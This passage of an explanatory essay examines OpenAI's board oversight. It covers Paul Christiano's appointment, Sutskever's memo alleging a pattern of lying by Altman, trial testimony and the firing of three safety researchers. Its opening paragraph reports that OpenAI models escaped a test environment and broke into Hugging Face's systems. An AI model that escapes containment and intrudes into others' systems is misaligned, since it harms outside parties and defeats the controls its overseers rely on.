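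However, a power over releases can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during testing, before any decision about release. The committee's remit also covers model development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the break-in. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had its own staff.

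### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation

The Foundation met Mowshowitz's second request after two and a half years, when it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. On joining, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

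Christiano has a vote only on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's, according to the OpenAI Foundation, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both. His appointment brought the Foundation to eleven directors and left the company with nine. The Foundation had promised that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who sat only on its own board, and his appointment appears to meet that commitment.

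Neither Kolter nor Christiano can vote on the company's board, which would ordinarily hire and fire its chief executive. Removing Altman there would take five of the nine directors' votes. The two safety specialists could act only through the Foundation, where they would need four more votes to replace the company's directors. Mowshowitz got both kinds of expert he wanted, but their seats give them more power to stop a model than to remove Altman.

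Christiano kept his government post and agreed to recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not limit his work for the Foundation, but it means the government loses the help of one of its best-known specialists on the tests that inform decisions about dangerous models.

AI safety researchers disagreed about the appointment. One who had also been affiliated with OpenAI resigned from a research community in which Christiano was influential, arguing that he could no longer speak honestly about companies building AGI. Others thought it sensible for some people to accept limits on what they could say publicly so they could argue from inside. One critic of OpenAI trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the committee proved useless. But the force of a director's threat to resign in public depends on his freedom to talk. When asked,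 Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement on leaving in 2021 and had never said so publicly.

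## What the board could learn about Altman

A board can act only on what it knows, and outside directors learn about a company mostly from its chief executive. Mowshowitz thought this was especially dangerous at OpenAI. The complaints he had read about Altman were less about any one lie than about a habit of telling different people different things. Each occasion was easy to overlook, and the problem showed "only in the pattern of many such incidents". Directors who meet a few times a year are unlikely to notice such a pattern, and the executives who work with Altman every day would have to complain about their own boss to report it.

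Mowshowitz predicted that if anyone inside OpenAI removed Altman, it would again seem to come out of nowhere, because the way Altman works hides trouble until things "blow up". This is hard to test on its own, since an honest chief executive would also produce no warning signs. Testing it requires evidence from people who saw Altman at work. Mowshowitz had little of that in March 2024, but much more is available now, a lot of it given under oath.

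### What Mowshowitz had to go on

Shortly before OpenAI published the summary of the WilmerHale review, The New York Times reported that Mira Murati had gone to some of the directors in October 2023 with concerns about Altman. She described what some people considered his playbook, which was to start by telling people what they wanted to hear. If they still disagreed, or took too long to decide, he would try to undermine their credibility. Murati had put some of this in a private memo to Altman, and she shared details of it with the board. Sutskever raised similar complaints that month. The newspaper's sources said some directors feared that both would quit and that others would follow.

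Murati told her staff that she had never gone to the board with feedback about Altman. She wrote that individual directors had come to her, that she had told them only what Altman already knew, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively". Sutskever's lawyer also denied that Sutskever had approached the board.

Mowshowitz decided that the newspaper and Murati could both be technically telling the truth, though he allowed that either might be lying. That seems generous, since they disagree about who started the conversation. But they agree on the more important point, that Murati had criticised Altman to the board.

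Mowshowitz also drew on a statement in which Toner and McCauley repeated the warning about deception they had given the investigators and said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI "accountable to the mission". He took this to mean that they thought the review had failed and had little faith in their successors. That is a fair reading of the tone. But they still gave no example of Altman's conduct, and they had already lost the staff's support in November by not saying what he had done.

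### Competing explanations of the firing

If the Times was right, the directors may have fired Altman mainly to keep Murati and Sutskever. Mowshowitz found this hard to believe. Losing two senior people would hurt, but OpenAI was bound to lose other valuable people by firing Altman, starting with Brockman, even if Altman went quietly. He thought the threat of resignations might have been the last of many provocations, which would explain why the directors acted when they did.

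He also noticed that the article didn't mention AI safety or any attempt by Altman to change the board. The second omission mattered more to him because his theory was that the firing grew out of a struggle for control of the board. He found support for this theory in an apology Altman wrote on the day he rejoined the board. Altman apologised for how he had behaved when he believed "a former board member was harming OpenAI", and wished he had shown "more grace and care".

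Altman did not name the director, but Mowshowitz was surely right that he meant Toner. Mowshowitz also inferred that Altman had used an unrelated matter as a pretext to remove her, and had misrepresented directors' views to one another to get their agreement. The apology confirms that Altman had a quarrel with a director and regretted how he handled it. Altman did not admit to a pretext or to misquoting anyone, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that he might have the details wrong.

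If the inference is correct, it is the most serious charge in the post. Directors who learn one another's opinions from the chief executive can each come to believe that the others have already decided. Two directors can easily expose the deception by comparing what he told them. Mowshowitz believed that Altman was caught this way, and that a chief executive who lies to the board to take it over has to be fired.

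### The cases against and for Altman

Mowshowitz also complained that Altman was reportedly trying to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips and electricity, which seemed to contradict the overhang argument, a common case for building AGI quickly. According to this argument, the world will keep accumulating powerful chips, so if developers wait, the first AGI will have a huge stock of computing power to draw on and could advance very abruptly. It is therefore safer to start while chips are scarce. But someone who believes this should not be in a hurry to make chips plentiful, and Mowshowitz thought that anyone who argued for both was "being disingenuous somewhere". OpenAI might reply that it would use the new chips as they arrived, so that no stock would build up. That would justify wanting the chips, but without a growing stock, the overhang argument gives no reason to hurry.

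He was also suspicious of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman personally owned, although he held no shares in OpenAI itself. According to Gwern, Altman explained that this had saved some paperwork and that he had forgotten to transfer the fund. The previous directors had confronted him about it. A board can check for itself who owns a fund, which it can't do with a remark Altman made to a colleague in private.

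Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote that Altman lies to people and that those who know it are often afraid to discuss it openly. Ladish heard this secondhand from people who had worked with Altman. Mowshowitz shared the concern and thought it extended beyond the board. If staff learn to keep bad news to themselves, Altman won't hear about safety problems either, which would be dangerous "even if Altman wants to proceed safely". This was one reason Mowshowitz doubted the whistleblower process.

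Mowshowitz still did not want Altman gone. He called Altman "above replacement", a baseball term for a player better than anyone the team could easily get instead. Altman had engaged seriously with the ideas about AI risk that Mowshowitz considers most important, and Mowshowitz believed that he "strives for what he believes is good". Mowshowitz would have swapped Altman for Emmett Shear if every other employee had stayed, but he knew they wouldn't. He even thought that someone in Altman's position ought to take risks and push hard.

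Altman can be a better choice than the heads of other technology companies and still be someone whose word a board should check. The comparison weakens any call to fire him, because directors have to consider who would come next, and it makes it more important to find an independent way to learn what he is doing.

### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He confirmed that he had sent the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, a 52-page memo about Altman. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The directors had asked for the memo after Sutskever talked to them, and he thought it was probably D'Angelo who wanted screenshots. He sent it in a self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he felt that, if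 Altman knew of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever said he had tried "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Mowshowitz had guessed nearly the same thing because the Times reported no particular incident. The employees who revolted in November 2023 complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence, but the directors had a 52-page memo of it. Publishing the memo would probably have exposed Murati, who had supplied most or all of its screenshots.

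The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost his job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. One section alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, misreporting Jason Kwon's opinion. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He suggested people the directors might talk to, but he knew of nobody who followed this up. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

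So the directors had learned of the pattern that Mowshowitz feared would stay hidden, mainly through one executive relaying another's account. They seem to have done little to check what they heard. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

The deposition gives less support to Mowshowitz's theory about Toner. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most board members were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several departures in 2023. So he wanted to fire Altman well before the quarrel over Toner, which followed an article she published that October. Sutskever disapproved of the article, discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at least once. This confirms that Altman took part in talks about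 removing her, but not that he misled anyone about them. The quarrel may still explain the timing of the firing. If an ally of Altman had taken Toner's seat, the votes against him would have fallen from four to three out of six.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked about Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever recalled brief merger talks on the weekend after the firing and thought Toner was the most supportive director. Toner has disputed his account. Either way, the talks came after the directors decided to fire Altman, so they are poor evidence of why they did it.

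Mowshowitz later concluded, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, that the firing had been mostly about lying and management, though he still thought Altman better than a typical replacement. He quoted Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who believed history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought Altman's problem with lying was severe even compared with his peers. He also thought the firing would have worked if Sutskever, Murati and the directors had explained themselves from the start. This is plausible, but a collection of small and partly secondhand incidents might not have persuaded employees who were about to sell their shares.

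### Testimony at the trial

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and jurors heard from most of the people involved. Toner testified by video that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said a starting point was when Sutskever approached her, which contradicts what his lawyer said in 2024.

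McCauley's evidence bears most directly on what reached the board. She said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed, and "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour, and others' reports to the board of a "toxic culture" in which people copied his dishonesty.

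Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had at times deceived her and had undermined her as technology chief. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony confirms the substance of the Times' report on her complaints and is consistent with her denial that she supported the firing. The directors had evidently mistaken her complaints about Altman for support for removing him.

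Shivon Zilis, a former director, gave a more concrete example. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". That is clearly a problem even without a wider pattern. But Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness, and she described poor communication, not a lie.

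The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo also came up again when Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert, said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the allegation was true, so his opinion isn't evidence for it.

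Altman testified on 12 May. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings". He accepted that trust had broken down. When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with would think he had misled them, Altman replied that he couldn't answer for other people. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that he also called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

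Altman's denial is about his intentions, so it could be true even if he gave the directors wrong information. But four former colleagues gave broadly similar accounts of his conduct, and "misunderstandings" is a weak explanation for so many. The accounts were not entirely independent, since Sutskever relied on Murati and the directors relied on both. Toner and McCauley had a decision to defend, and Murati now runs her own AI company. Sutskever's evidence is the hardest to attribute to self-interest, because he owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion.

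The verdict did not settle any of this. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would not have required a finding on whether Altman lied to his directors in 2023.

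### Gwern's forecasts and Mowshowitz's tests

Mowshowitz's post includes several forecasts that Gwern made just before OpenAI announced the result of the review.

| Gwern's forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on 1 June 2024 | 85% | Yes |
| The new board includes Altman | 60% | Yes, from 8 March 2024 |
| Sutskever leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of 2024 | 90% | Yes, he left in May |
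| Murati leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of 2024 | 75% | Yes, she left in September |
| OpenAI does not release the full report | 85% | Yes, but WilmerHale never wrote one |
| Serious efforts to build chip factories continue | 75% | Unclear, as Gwern set no deadline or measure |
| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | No, Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 |

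Leaving out the chip factories, Gwern's probabilities implied four or five correct predictions out of six, and all six turned out the way Gwern thought more likely. Gwern predicted well who would win, but that is much weaker evidence of whether Altman deserved to, since an innocent chief executive who survived an investigation would probably also have kept his job and regained his seat.

Mowshowitz set some tests of his own. He hoped Sutskever would return to running superalignment, OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and be free to speak about it. Failing that, he wanted Sutskever "fully extracted" from the company. The second happened when Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led the project with him, also left, so the board lost the two people best placed to warn it about that work.

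Another test was whether OpenAI would, as Mowshowitz feared, rush out a "GPT-5" within a few months, with less testing than GPT-4 had received. It did not do so. OpenAI had only just begun training its next leading model around the end of May 2024, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 17 months after Mowshowitz's post.

### Can staff raise concerns?

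In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for whistleblower protection. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline suits an employee who has seen a safety test skipped, but it is much less useful to an executive in Murati's position, because reporting what Altman told her in private would more or less identify her. Speaking out was hard for former employees too, who wrote that OpenAI had made them either give up the right to criticise it or lose shares worth millions of dollars.

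The most recent evidence is a dispute over three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose dismissal became public on 1 October 2026. A week later they wrote in a public letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, using access that it had given her for recruiting and that she had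 asked it to remove. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But its remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong either, so a cautious employee could easily decide to tell METR or the safety committee less than before.
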